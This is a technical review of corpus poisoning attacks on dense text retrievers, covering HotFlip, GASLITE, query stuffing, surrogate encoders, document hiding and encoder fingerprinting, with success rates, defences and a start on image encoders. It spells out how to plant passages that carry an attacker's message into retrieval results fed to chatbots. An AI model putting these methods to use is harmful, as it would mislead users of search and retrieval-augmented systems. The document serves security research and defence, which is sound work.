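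For a mixed group, the attacker can plant several passages, each aimed at a different subgroup. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best way to divide the group is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. In practice, attackers use k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters around their means, and craft one passage per cluster.

### Why text is harder than pixels

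Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change it gradually the way they can change pixel values. The encoder maps each token to a vector, and the attacker can compute a gradient for that vector. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token, so the attacker can't write it into a document.

An attacker cannot try every possible passage. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that a passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about 10¹³⁵ forms. Even finding the best single-token replacement by brute force takes a lot of computation, because a 50-token passage and BERT's 30,522-token vocabulary allow about 1.5 million replacements, and testing each one means running the encoder again.

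### HotFlip

The usual way around this comes from *HotFlip* (2017), in which Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues attacked classifiers that process text one character at a time. They used the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. If s is the score the attacker wants to raise, g is its gradient at one token's vector, and the attacker swaps the token with vector e_old for one with vector e_new, then

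$$s_{\text{after}}\approx s_{\text{before}}+(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot g$$

This first-order approximation treats the score as if it changed along a straight line. The old token is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the candidates by e_new · g.

If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and three candidate tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), their dot products with the gradient are 0.5, −0.2 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the third looks best. A current token at (1, 1) has an estimate of 0.3, so swapping in the third candidate should raise the score by about 0.5. One matrix multiplication gives these estimates for the whole vocabulary.

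The estimates are rough because replacing a token changes its embedding substantially, and the gradient is reliable only for small changes. When Su and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings, the top-ranked replacement by gradient estimate was truly the best only 9% of the time, and among the ten best 58% of the time. So the attacker uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then runs the encoder on each shortlisted version and keeps the best. Suppose the passage now scores 0.57, and the three candidates would score 0.61, 0.52 and 0.55. The attacker takes the first, even though the third had the higher estimate. If no candidate scores above 0.57, the attacker keeps the original token.

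Attacks on classifiers often restrict their edits to preserve the text's meaning. According to *OutFlip* (2021), when HotFlip swaps whole words, the new word must be similar enough to the old one and be the same part of speech. A planted passage doesn't need these restrictions, so the search is much easier.

### One passage for many queries

Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip to retrieval in 2023. They grouped training queries into clusters with k-means and started each planted passage from a random corpus passage, cut to 50 tokens. At each step, they picked a random position in the planted passage, used the gradient for a batch of 64 queries to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and kept the best one if it improved the passage's score. Over 5,000 steps, they computed exact scores for up to half a million replacements per passage.

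The crafted passages look like nonsense with a few topical words mixed in. One aimed at basketball questions includes "bulls", "russell" and "baskets" alongside "parades" and "arbitration".

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code. The table compares the original attack success rates at 20 with theirs on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The corpus held 2.7 million ordinary passages. Contriever-ms is Contriever further trained on labelled pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries. ANCE is another encoder trained on labelled pairs.

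| Encoder | 1 passage: original | 1 passage: rerun | 10 passages: original | 10 passages: rerun | 50 passages: original | 50 passages: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

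Most of the figures agree reasonably well, but those for Contriever-ms do not. Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typing error, and had received no reply when they asked. A single typing error can't fully explain the difference, because all the original figures for this encoder are lower than the rerun's. On MS MARCO, 50 passages reached 34.9% of queries in the original and 95.3% in the rerun. Contriever-ms was probably much easier to fool than the 2023 paper suggested. DPR and ANCE resisted small numbers of passages, but with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues fooled every encoder they tested on at least half of the queries.

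Crafted passages can also be retrieved for queries the attack was not built for. When 50 passages crafted from Natural Questions against Contriever were added to other collections, at least one appeared in the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about financial documents, 97.2% of questions from Quora and 90.0% of queries about Covid-19 research. The lowest rate was 69.6%, on a collection of arguments. Contriever was the easiest to fool of the encoders compared, so the same passages may not work as widely against a typical encoder.

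Zhong and colleagues tested whether the planted passages worked on new questions only because those questions resembled the training ones. For each new question, they found the most similar training question and inserted only the planted passage that worked best on that training question. The success rate fell from 94.1% to 74.5% on the financial questions and from 76.1% to 25.2% on a collection of scientific papers, so much of the success came from passages aimed at quite different questions. Those passages acted as hubs, which are near neighbours of a very large range of queries.

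The attacker can also include a chosen message in the passage. Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed false claim that the government was poisoning people, and optimised only the rest. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, one such passage reached 11.7% of queries and ten reached 59.6%, compared with 84.2% and 98.1% without the fixed text.

Two other search methods, ColBERT and BM25, were harder to fool. ColBERT stores a separate vector for every token and combines the matches, so changing one token matters less. With fifty adversarial passages of 50 tokens each, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of queries, and lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. Against BM25, which matches keywords, the same kind of optimisation produced passages such as "what" repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20 for any query.

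### A better shortlist and a faster gradient

HotFlip picks the position to change at random, and at many positions no replacement helps. Su and colleagues' method, approximate greedy gradient descent, spreads its shortlist of candidate replacements over the whole passage. With 30 positions and room for 150 candidates, it tests the five most promising tokens at each position. If none improves the passage, it moves on to the next five at each position rather than risk testing the same ones again. In one comparison on Contriever, its shortlist contained the best available candidate more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's.

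This helped more against some encoders than others. With one planted passage, the success rate at 20 on Natural Questions rose from 65.7% to 80.9% for ANCE, but only from 91.1% to 92.5% for Contriever and from 2.0% to 2.2% for DPR. On financial questions, passages built from Natural Questions against Contriever did slightly worse than HotFlip's (64.9% against 69.7%), though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Su and colleagues also tried random shortlists, still with the exact check. These reached 80.2% for Contriever, which suggests that trial and error can achieve most of the attack's success against a weak encoder, but only 31.0% for ANCE.

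These rates are not comparable with those of Zhong and colleagues because Su and colleagues searched only 10,000 sampled passages, which gave the planted passage far fewer competitors. With one planted passage, HotFlip's success rate against ANCE was 65.7% in this small corpus and 1.0% in the full one. The passages and the number of steps also differed, but corpus size probably explains most of the gap.

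Li and colleagues mainly made the attack faster. The 2023 code computed a gradient for each query in the batch and averaged the gradients, which took about four hours per passage on their hardware. Li and colleagues instead averaged the query embeddings first and computed a single gradient, which cut the time to 15 minutes. Their version succeeded slightly less often against the two Contriever models and about as often or more often against the others.

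When attacking Contriever with one passage, however, the faster version varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points compared with 2.7 for the slower one. Li and colleagues attribute this to using one gradient in place of a sum of many. That seems unlikely, because the gradient of an average dot product equals the average of the gradients. The difference probably comes from something else in the code, or from chance, since there were only five runs.

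The attack can also be run without any queries, by targeting the means of clusters of passages. Planting adversarial passages equal in number to 0.01% of the corpus (about one in the argument collection and six in the financial one) gave a top-20 success rate of over 80% for both Contriever models but had little effect on DPR.

### GASLITE

Ben-Tov and Sharif, whose paper appeared at the security conference CCS in 2025, wanted to know how encoders behave in the worst case, and thought that attacks based on plain HotFlip were too weak to show it. Their passages begin with a message the attacker wants people to read, followed by an optimised string of 100 tokens called the trigger. The algorithm, GASLITE, works as follows:

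1. Compute the mean embedding of the sample queries.
2. Have GPT-2, a small language model, continue the message, and use the continuation as the first version of the trigger.
3. Make 50 variants of the trigger, each with one random token replaced. Compute the gradient for every variant and average the results at each position.
4. Choose 20 positions at random. At the first, shortlist the 128 tokens with the highest estimates, discard those that would not survive conversion to text, run the encoder on the rest and keep the best. Then do the same at the next position, starting from the updated trigger.
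5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times.

Averaging the gradient over many similar texts improves the shortlist, because a gradient from a single text can be misleading a short distance away, while the average describes the wider neighbourhood. Making several replacements per round saves time because one averaged gradient can be used for up to 20 of them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured what each part of the algorithm contributes by removing it. They planted one passage against the E5 encoder and tested it on the Harry Potter queries they had used to build it. With the full algorithm, the passage reached the top 10 for 84.6% of these queries. The rate was 80.7% with one replacement per round, 74.4% without the conversion check, and 71.2% without gradient averaging. It fell to 7.2% when they dropped the averaging and also returned to summing the scores of individual queries. The same passage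 maximises both the sum and the mean, so the drop reflects how slow the sum is to compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that their code favours the mean.

### The text has to work, not only the tokens

The conversion check in step 4 deals with a problem that earlier attacks had mostly ignored. An attack optimises a list of tokens, but the attacker can upload only text, which the target system may split into different tokens. One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples contains the tokens di, se, rc and itia. Together these spell "disercitia", which BERT's tokeniser splits into di, ser, cit and ia. The encoder then receives a different list from the one the attacker optimised, and produces a different embedding. GASLITE converts every candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens have changed.

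An attack can lose much of its effect if the attacker doesn't check that its optimized tokens stay the same when converted to text and tokenized again. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran Zhong and colleagues' attack on single known queries and measured the uploaded text. Against E5, it reached the top 10 for 35.3% of queries, while pasting the query after the attacker's message, called stuffing, reached 58.8%. They found that the attack did poorly mainly because its tokens had changed. Zhong and colleagues had scored the token lists directly, so their 2023 success rates probably overstate what someone who can only submit text would achieve.

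Their passages also tended to contain special tokens, such as the one that marks a masked word. A carefully built system treats these tokens in uploaded text as ordinary characters, which would weaken the passages further. GASLITE does not use special tokens.

### What the attacker knows about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine widely used encoders on MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, and varied how much the attacker knew about the queries.

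When the attacker knew the exact query and planted one passage for it, GASLITE's passage ranked first for all 50 queries on each of the nine encoders. For a query about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the planted passage opened with an insult to disabled people and continued with a jumble that included "cassidy", "horse" and "nickname". Under E5, its similarity to the query was 0.976, while the passage with the right answer scored 0.905.

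GASLITE's passages ranked first for 96% of queries on two newer encoders built from large language models, Stella and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding. Plain stuffing did at least as well on Qwen3, at 98%, so an attacker who knows the query may not need gradients or weights.

In a more realistic case, the attacker knows the topic of the queries but not their wording. Someone trying to damage a product's reputation, for instance, might want to reach everyone who asks about it. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including iPhones, vaccines, mortgages and Boston. For each topic, they built ten passages from half of the relevant queries and tested them on the other half. For arbitrary queries, they built 100 passages from 25,000 training queries and tested them on about 7,000 others. The table gives success rates at 10, and the last column covers a hypothetical attack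 explained below.

| Encoder | One topic, 10 passages | Arbitrary queries, 100 passages | Arbitrary queries, perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-ms | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
| GTR-T5 | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
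| MiniLM | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

When the queries covered a single topic, ten crafted passages in a corpus of 8.8 million were enough to reach the top 10 for most queries on six of the nine encoders. In the same setting, Zhong and colleagues' method succeeded on an average of 16% of queries, and stuffing on 1%. The newer encoders were still vulnerable, with rates of 43.0% for Qwen3-Embedding and 20.3% for Stella.

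Some of the test queries were similar to ones the attacker already had. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% that were least similar to any known query, success against E5 fell from 72% to 59% for queries about mortgages and from 64% to 57% for queries about iPhones, so most of the effect remained. The attacker doesn't always need a log of real queries, since about 250 queries written by a language model sometimes worked nearly as well.

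Arbitrary queries were much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the results as 5% to 20% for most encoders, but only four of the nine fall in that range. Both Contriever models are far above it, and three encoders are below. A later section discusses the reasons for these differences.

The passages also worked outside the test collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif inserted the ten they had made for Harry Potter queries and MiniLM into the first of the seven novels. They then loaded all seven into OpenWebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM by default. OpenWebUI split the books into chunks by its own rules, often merging a planted passage with ordinary text. Planted material still reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions about Harry's character, and 35% of the answers turned negative. When the message was inserted without the trigger, the figures were 5% and 0%.

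In another test, ten passages were crafted to make E5 rank an invented phone brand highly, and 200 passages about competing phones were added to the corpus. The brand appeared in the top 10 results for 76.2% of unseen queries from people looking for a phone. The iPhone appeared about as often, with about 115,000 passages mentioning it. Crafting each passage took at most about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, so all ten would take less than half a day.

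### How much room is left for better attacks

A low success rate can mean that the encoder is robust or that the search for words was poor. To distinguish the two, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by placing a vector exactly at the mean of each query cluster, as if GASLITE had found words that the encoder maps to that point.

On single topics, GASLITE achieved most of what the perfect attack did on every encoder. For arbitrary queries, the results varied more by encoder, as the last two columns of the table show. Against Arctic, GASLITE reached 18.6% and the perfect attack 81.1%. GASLITE failed to find text that lands on the vulnerable points that exist, so Arctic's low rate is a poor guide to how it would do against a better search. E5 has the same kind of gap. For MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, even perfectly placed vectors reached only about 1% of queries, so better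 wording alone would gain the attacker almost nothing. More passages would help, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulations with up to 1,000 passages gave higher rates.

A real attack could outperform the simulated perfect attack, which is perfect only at matching the cluster means. Another way of dividing the queries could do better. For MiniLM with fewer than 100 passages, a method that repeatedly picks the point covering the most remaining queries beat k-means by about half a percentage point, although it needs access to the corpus. For dot-product encoders, a real attack can also produce longer vectors than the simulation, which uses a length that about 1% of ordinary passages exceed.

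### Searching in continuous space

All of these methods swap tokens one at a time. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) instead change the vectors, then convert the result back to text. They start from an existing document and try to produce a meaningless one to which the encoder gives almost the same embedding.

Their method uses the vectors that the encoder outputs for every token in the document. They first train a reconstruction model to recover the original tokens from these vectors, which it does with about 99% accuracy. Then, for each document, they train a small network φ that alters the vectors e, using the loss

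$$L=\lVert\varphi(e)-e\rVert^2-\min(\mathrm{CE},\,5)$$

where the first term stands for the mean squared difference. It keeps the altered vectors close to the originals. CE is the cross-entropy between the original tokens and the reconstruction model's output, and it grows as the reconstructed text departs from the original. Subtracting it rewards different words. The cap at 5 stops the network from pursuing different words at any cost to closeness. Every step is continuous, so ordinary gradient descent works on the whole document at once.

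"Unsupervised" in the title means that the attacker knows nothing about the queries, not that the encoder was trained without labels. The main target, SimLM, and the other encoders attacked using their weights had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO's labelled pairs, so the results are not evidence about encoders trained without them.

For up to 100 queries from each of six datasets, Li, Lupart and colleagues crafted a counterpart to the top document and added it to the corpus. On Natural Questions this took 128 seconds per document, compared with 588 for the accelerated version of HotFlip. The text also had a perplexity of 231 instead of 8,022. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and the difference matters for the filters that a later section examines.

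Li, Lupart and colleagues call the two methods comparable in effectiveness. That is fair for the top 50, where theirs did better on four of the six datasets. In the top 10 it did worse on all six, with 49.0% against 77.3% on Natural Questions and 37.0% against 58.0% on financial questions. One likely reason is that the encoder has to re-encode the reconstructed text, and the new embedding may not match the vectors that φ produced. They did not compare their method with GASLITE, which aims to show the reader a message of the attacker's choice, whereas theirs aims to fill the results with useless text.

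## Can a text encoder be fooled by someone who lacks its weights?

An attacker who lacks a text encoder's weights can still fool it, although most passages crafted against one encoder are useless against another. The attacker can use wording that nearly all encoders treat alike, train an imitation of the target, or find out which encoder the system runs and download it. All three approaches have worked in experiments, though some worked much better than others.

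### Why crafted nonsense rarely transfers

To measure transfer, researchers build adversarial passages using one encoder and add them to a corpus that another encoder searches. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages succeeded on fewer than 0.5% of queries when the two encoders were closely related, such as when passages built on Contriever were tested on Contriever-ms. The rate was zero between different families of encoder, and passages built on Contriever also failed to fool BM25, a keyword method. Li and colleagues (2025) reran HotFlip and also got transfer rates of mostly 0.0%. Li and colleagues (2026) found direct transfer largely ineffective for encoders built from large language models.

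The result for Contriever-ms is surprising because that encoder is just Contriever with further training. The 2025 rerun attributes the failures to differences in how encoders represent individual tokens. This explanation is plausible for unrelated encoders but less so for this pair, since further training probably changed the token vectors only a little.

An experiment by Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, gives a better idea of what does transfer. They added 30 optimised tokens to a query on one subject so that a chosen encoder would return a particular passage on another subject. With no limit on token choice, 99.2% of the additions contained at least one word from the target passage, and the passage reached the top three in 99.4% of cases on the intended encoder and 56.2% on others. When they barred the half of the vocabulary closest in meaning to the passage,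 the rate fell only to 91.4% on the intended encoder but to 3.0% on the others.

An optimiser can succeed in two ways. It can use words related to the target, which most encoders have learned to match, or it can use unrelated tokens that happen to move one encoder's embedding towards the target. Only the related words transfer well to other encoders. Garra and colleagues altered queries, not passages, but the same distinction probably explains the earlier failures. A passage aimed at thousands of mixed questions can't contain the words of all of them, so it has to rely mostly on tokens that work on one encoder.

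### Copying the query and hiding text in relevant passages

An attacker who can guess a query needs no optimiser. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested inserting the query into an unrelated passage and inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. The second attack lets an attacker deliver a message alongside useful text. Neither attack requires any access to the encoder, though the first requires the query and the second requires a passage that already answers it.

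The experiments used five encoders, queries from two years of TREC (a long-running evaluation of search systems), and MS MARCO's passages as the corpus. The table gives the share of crafted passages that reached the top five. This is stricter than the attack success rate at k, because it counts each crafted passage separately. "Scrambled" passages consist of random words. E5-unsup is E5 before training on labelled pairs, and E5-sup is the finished version.

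| Encoder | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled passage | Unrelated sentence at end of relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 42.9% | 74.6% | 59.6% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% | 34.0% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| E5-sup | 0.0% | 46.8% | 53.4% | 83.7% |
| E5-unsup | 18.4% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| Arctic | 4.3% | 42.5% | 63.3% | 83.9% |

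In the first three columns, the attacker put the query at the start of the passage. One copy rarely helped, but three copies put a random passage in the top five about 40% of the time. The low figures for one copy seem to conflict with the GASLITE experiments, where pasting the query once after the attacker's message did at least as well as optimisation on Qwen3-Embedding. The encoders differ, but dilution probably contributes too, since MS MARCO passages average about 58 words and a short query makes up little of that. Tamber and Lin suggest that scrambled words may dilute the query less because they have no topic of their own.

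Results also depend on the kind of query. When a scrambled passage contained one copy of the query, BGE-large ranked it first for 2.8% of the 2019 TREC queries, but for 85.6% of the queries in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims to be checked. A passage that repeats a claim resembles a relevant document more closely than one that repeats a question does. Stuffing is also much more effective on text that is already nearly relevant. When Tamber and Lin added the query to passages that BGE-large had ranked fifth, 54.6% of them rose to first place.

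The last column is more worrying for systems that pass retrieved text to a language model. On every encoder, more than half of the relevant passages stayed in the top five with an unrelated sentence attached. Passages with hateful sentences stayed there at least as often as those with random ones. An attacker can also use a passage written by GPT-4o instead of finding a relevant one. With a random sentence inserted at the start, generated passages of about 100 words ranked first for 15% to 39% of queries, depending on the encoder.

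Tamber and Lin also asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to judge relevance. It rejected nearly all the stuffed passages, but it rated more than 90% of the relevant passages with an inserted sentence as highly or perfectly relevant. Those ratings are arguably correct, since the passages still answered the query. A better relevance model won't necessarily reject an attacker's sentence, because a passage can be relevant without being trustworthy.

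### What the defences cost

Tamber and Lin's first defence was a classifier trained to recognise passages with inserted text. The version trained on random sentences missed at most about 2% of passages with inserted queries or keywords. It usually missed about 1% of those with inserted sentences, but 9% to 13% in a collection of Covid-19 research. It also flagged 1.16% of MS MARCO's own passages, so a filter would wrongly remove about 100,000 of them. Like most such filters, the classifier works best on the kind of attack in its training data. A second version, trained on hateful sentences, missed 12% to 26% of passages with inserted random sentences and flagged 12.6% of a collection of financial forum posts.

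Their other defence changed the encoder itself. They trained BGE-base further with the usual contrastive loss, but added crafted passages to the wrong answers:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,x_j)/\tau'}+\sum_j e^{s(q,y_j)/\tau'}}$$

Here p is the right passage for query q, the p_j are all the relevant passages in the batch, the x_j are relevant passages with an unrelated sentence inserted, and the y_j are unrelated passages with a query or its keywords inserted. The second temperature, τ′, controls how strongly training pushes the crafted passages away. For a crafted passage with a similarity of 0.8, raising τ′ from 0.01 to 0.011 shrinks its term by a factor of more than a thousand, from e⁸⁰ to about e⁷²·⁷.

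The next table compares the original encoder with the retrained ones. Attack figures are the share of passages with an inserted query that reached the top five, averaged over all insertion methods. Search quality is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top.

| Encoder | TREC 2019: attack | TREC 2019: quality | SciFact: attack | SciFact: quality | Financial posts: attack | Financial posts: quality |
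|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 0.702 | 80.3% | 0.741 | 56.9% | 0.406 |
| Retrained, τ′ = 0.011 | 2.6% | 0.710 | 37.3% | 0.691 | 14.9% | 0.308 |
| Retrained, τ′ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.709 | 12.1% | 0.638 | 2.4% | 0.258 |

On the TREC queries, which resemble the training data, the defence nearly eliminated the attack without reducing search quality. On financial posts, it reduced search quality by more than a third. Further training without crafted passages gave a score of 0.396 on those posts, so the defence itself caused nearly all of the drop. One likely reason is that legitimate forum posts often repeat the question or wander off the subject, and the new loss function penalises both. The tests used the same kinds of insertion as the training, so they don't show how the encoder would handle an attacker who knew about the defence and varied the wording.

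### Learning from a system's rankings

Some attackers can also run searches on the target. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker sees only a ranked list of ten documents for each query and can add documents to the corpus. They attacked one encoder, coCondenser, which they had trained on MS MARCO.

The attacker first trains a surrogate encoder to imitate the target. For each training query, the attacker collects the ten results, then submits each one as a new query, which returns up to a hundred more documents in total. The contrastive loss treats the first ten results as right answers, documents from the second round as difficult wrong answers, and results for other queries as easy wrong answers. This takes eleven searches per training query.

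The attacker then collects documents related to the target query in the same way, groups them by their surrogate embeddings and picks a typical document from each of five groups. Each of these is appended to the document that the attacker wants to promote. Finally, the attacker replaces words with synonyms to reduce

$$0.4\,\lVert f(d')-c\rVert^2+0.6\,\big(1-\cos(f(d'),f(q))\big)$$

where f is the surrogate, d′ the altered document, c the embedding of the appended document and q the query. The first term keeps the combined text close to a real document on the subject, and the second brings it closer to the query.

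On MS MARCO's full documents, the attack brought 55.4% of documents originally ranked 101st to 200th into the top ten, and 34.9% of those ranked below 1,000th. Randomly inserting query terms did the same for 37.8% and 15.1%. For the collection of shorter passages, Wei and colleagues report only how many reached the top 100 or top 1,000, which matters little if the system returns ten. The exact values also call for some caution, because on a mixed set of full documents, 36.1% reached the top ten and 75.4% the top 100, and no mixture of the three difficulty levels could produce both figures.

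When Wei and colleagues ran the attack with the target's own weights, the share reaching the top ten rose only from 35.2% to 38.8%. They take this as evidence that the surrogate imitates the target well. It may also mean that the weights don't help much when the attacker can only append a real document and swap synonyms. The white-box GASLITE attack, which can use any tokens, produced text that ranked first for nearly every query the attacker knew in advance. A test with an untrained or unrelated surrogate would show how much the imitation contributes.

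Re-ordering the results with a second-stage model that reads the query and document together removed much of the attack's benefit. Even for the easiest targets, only 13.5% of the crafted documents that had reached the top 100 stayed in the top ten afterward.

### Hiding a document is a different problem

An attacker may instead want to remove a document from the results, such as an unfavourable review on a page that anyone can edit. This is easier in one respect than promoting a document, which requires moving its embedding into a small region near the query, closer than millions of others. To hide a document, the attacker only has to move its embedding out of that region, and almost any direction works. The same edit can therefore hide the document from two encoders even if they embed the edited version differently.

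Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, assume an attacker who can read the document and append ten tokens, but who knows nothing about the encoder, the corpus or the users' queries. The attacker uses a surrogate g, in this case the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, and tries to solve

$$\min_{d'}\ \max_{X}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'),g(X)\big)$$

where d′ is the edited document and X ranges over texts on the same topic. A language model writes several likely queries as a starting point. The method then alternates between changing the ten tokens to move the document away from the closest query and changing the queries to move them back towards the document. The aim is to find an edit that works for queries the attacker did not foresee. Li and colleagues also found that the attack usually transferred better when they compared the surrogate's initial word vectors instead of its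 final embeddings.

They tested seven encoders on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The table gives the average share of relevant documents in the top 50, before and after editing all of them. For the last column, a language model wrote the added text after being given the real query and told to make the document harder to find.

| Encoder | Original | Surrogate attack | Language model told to hide the document |
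|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 49.4% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 46.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 43.7% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 45.9% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.2% |

The surrogate attack lowered every figure, but usually by one to four percentage points. The largest drop was on Qwen1.5-7B, a bigger version of the surrogate, so some of that drop probably comes from quirks the two models share. Most of the documents that would have been found without the edits were still found. Tamber and Lin similarly found that relevant passages usually kept their place after someone added an unrelated sentence. This tolerance for unrelated text makes documents hard to hide, and it also lets an attacker easily insert a message into a document that is still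 likely to be retrieved.

The last column shows, by accident, that the effect of query-related text transfers between encoders. The language model apparently wrote such text despite its instructions, and this made the documents easier to find on all seven encoders.

Li and colleagues also reversed their method to promote a randomly chosen document for every economics query. The share of queries that returned it in the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. They describe this as a possible starting point, but the effect is far too weak to be a working attack. They also do not expect the method to move a relevant document further up the rankings.

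### Finding out which encoder a system uses

Many operators use a public encoder without saying which one. Garra and colleagues showed that an outsider can often identify it by running searches on the system, a technique called fingerprinting. They set up 53 systems, each with a different encoder. Their attacker had access to 19 of the encoders and was supposed to answer "unknown" for the other 34.

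If the system shows its ranked results, an attacker can identify its encoder with ordinary queries. The attacker submits 20 queries, gathers all the returned passages into a small corpus, and searches it with each candidate encoder. The candidate that exactly reproduces the system's rankings is the match. With only the top two results visible in order, this method correctly identified all 53 encoders.

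If a chatbot shows only its final answer, the attacker needs a different way to identify its encoder. For each candidate encoder, the attacker crafts queries that ask the chatbot to describe its retrieved context and mention one subject, such as George Washington. Added tokens steer that encoder alone towards passages about another subject, such as Harry Potter. The method excludes words related to Harry Potter because they could steer other encoders too. On the intended encoder, an average of 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with 3.8 on the others. If the chatbot describes its context as being about Harry Potter, it probably uses that candidate encoder.

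With 190 such queries, the method was right for 49 of the 53 encoders, or 92.5%, though always answering "unknown" would score 64%. In a harder test on the OpenWebUI chat application, which rewrites queries before searching, the method was right for 44. It identified 16 of the 19 known encoders but mistook six of the 34 unknown ones for known ones. The document collection covered only two subjects, which may have caused some of the false matches. Systems that combine embeddings with keyword search remain untested.

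Fingerprinting turns a black-box problem into a white-box one if the system runs a public encoder with unmodified weights and the attacker has included that encoder among the candidates. The attacker can then download the weights and craft passages offline. The match has to be exact or nearly exact. In several tests the method misidentified one version of the Nomic encoder as the next, and passages crafted for Contriever failed on Contriever-ms, which suggests that even such a small error could ruin an attack.

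An attacker who identifies a closed encoder still lacks its weights but may be able to buy access to its embeddings. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) showed that such access to an OpenAI encoder was enough to plant ten passages that reached the top ten for most unseen queries on one topic.

### How much protection secrecy gives

Hiding which public encoder a system uses gives little protection once outsiders can search the system. They can identify the encoder with a few hundred queries at most, or about twenty if they can see the rankings. An operator might notice the strange queries needed for a chatbot, but the ordinary queries used on other systems would be hard to tell from normal use.

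Keeping the weights secret offers more protection. If an organisation trains a public encoder further on its own data and keeps the result private, passages built for the public version would probably be much less effective. But the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from HotFlip passages on a few older encoders, and a stronger attack might transfer better. An attacker who can search the system could also train a surrogate encoder, as Wei and colleagues did.

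The benefit of keeping an encoder's weights secret depends on what the attacker wants. Getting a few passages retrieved for thousands of unpredictable queries seems to require the weights, or at least the embeddings, so secrecy is a real obstacle. It does almost nothing against someone who can guess a particular question and repeat it in a planted passage, or who adds a false sentence to a page that already answers the question.

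## How are image and multimodal encoders fooled?

An attacker who has an image encoder's weights can move an image's embedding close to almost any chosen target, often with changes too small for people to notice. With some encoders, a single altered photograph ranks first for most searches of a collection. As with text, images crafted for one encoder rarely fool another unless the two are closely related.

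### Following the gradient in pixel space

The attacker picks a target embedding t, such as that of a caption, and looks for a small change δ to the image x that brings its embedding close to t:

$$\min_{\delta}\ 1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,t\big)\qquad\text{with every }|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

PGD, the usual attack on classifiers, also works on encoders. Moving every pixel value by the perturbation budget ε, in whichever direction increases the similarity, raises it by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the gradient averages 0.0005 in absolute value, changing each pixel value by 1/255 raises the similarity by about 0.3.

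*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova et al., 2025) points out that text attackers cannot use the gradient to edit their input directly, because the vocabulary lookup stops the gradient from reaching the text. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are limited to 256 levels, but rounding to the nearest level changes a value by at most half a level, so an image attacker does not need to shortlist replacements and test them.

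### Adversarial illusions

Multimodal encoders map different kinds of input into one space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". The best known is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. ImageBind extends this to sound and several other kinds of input.

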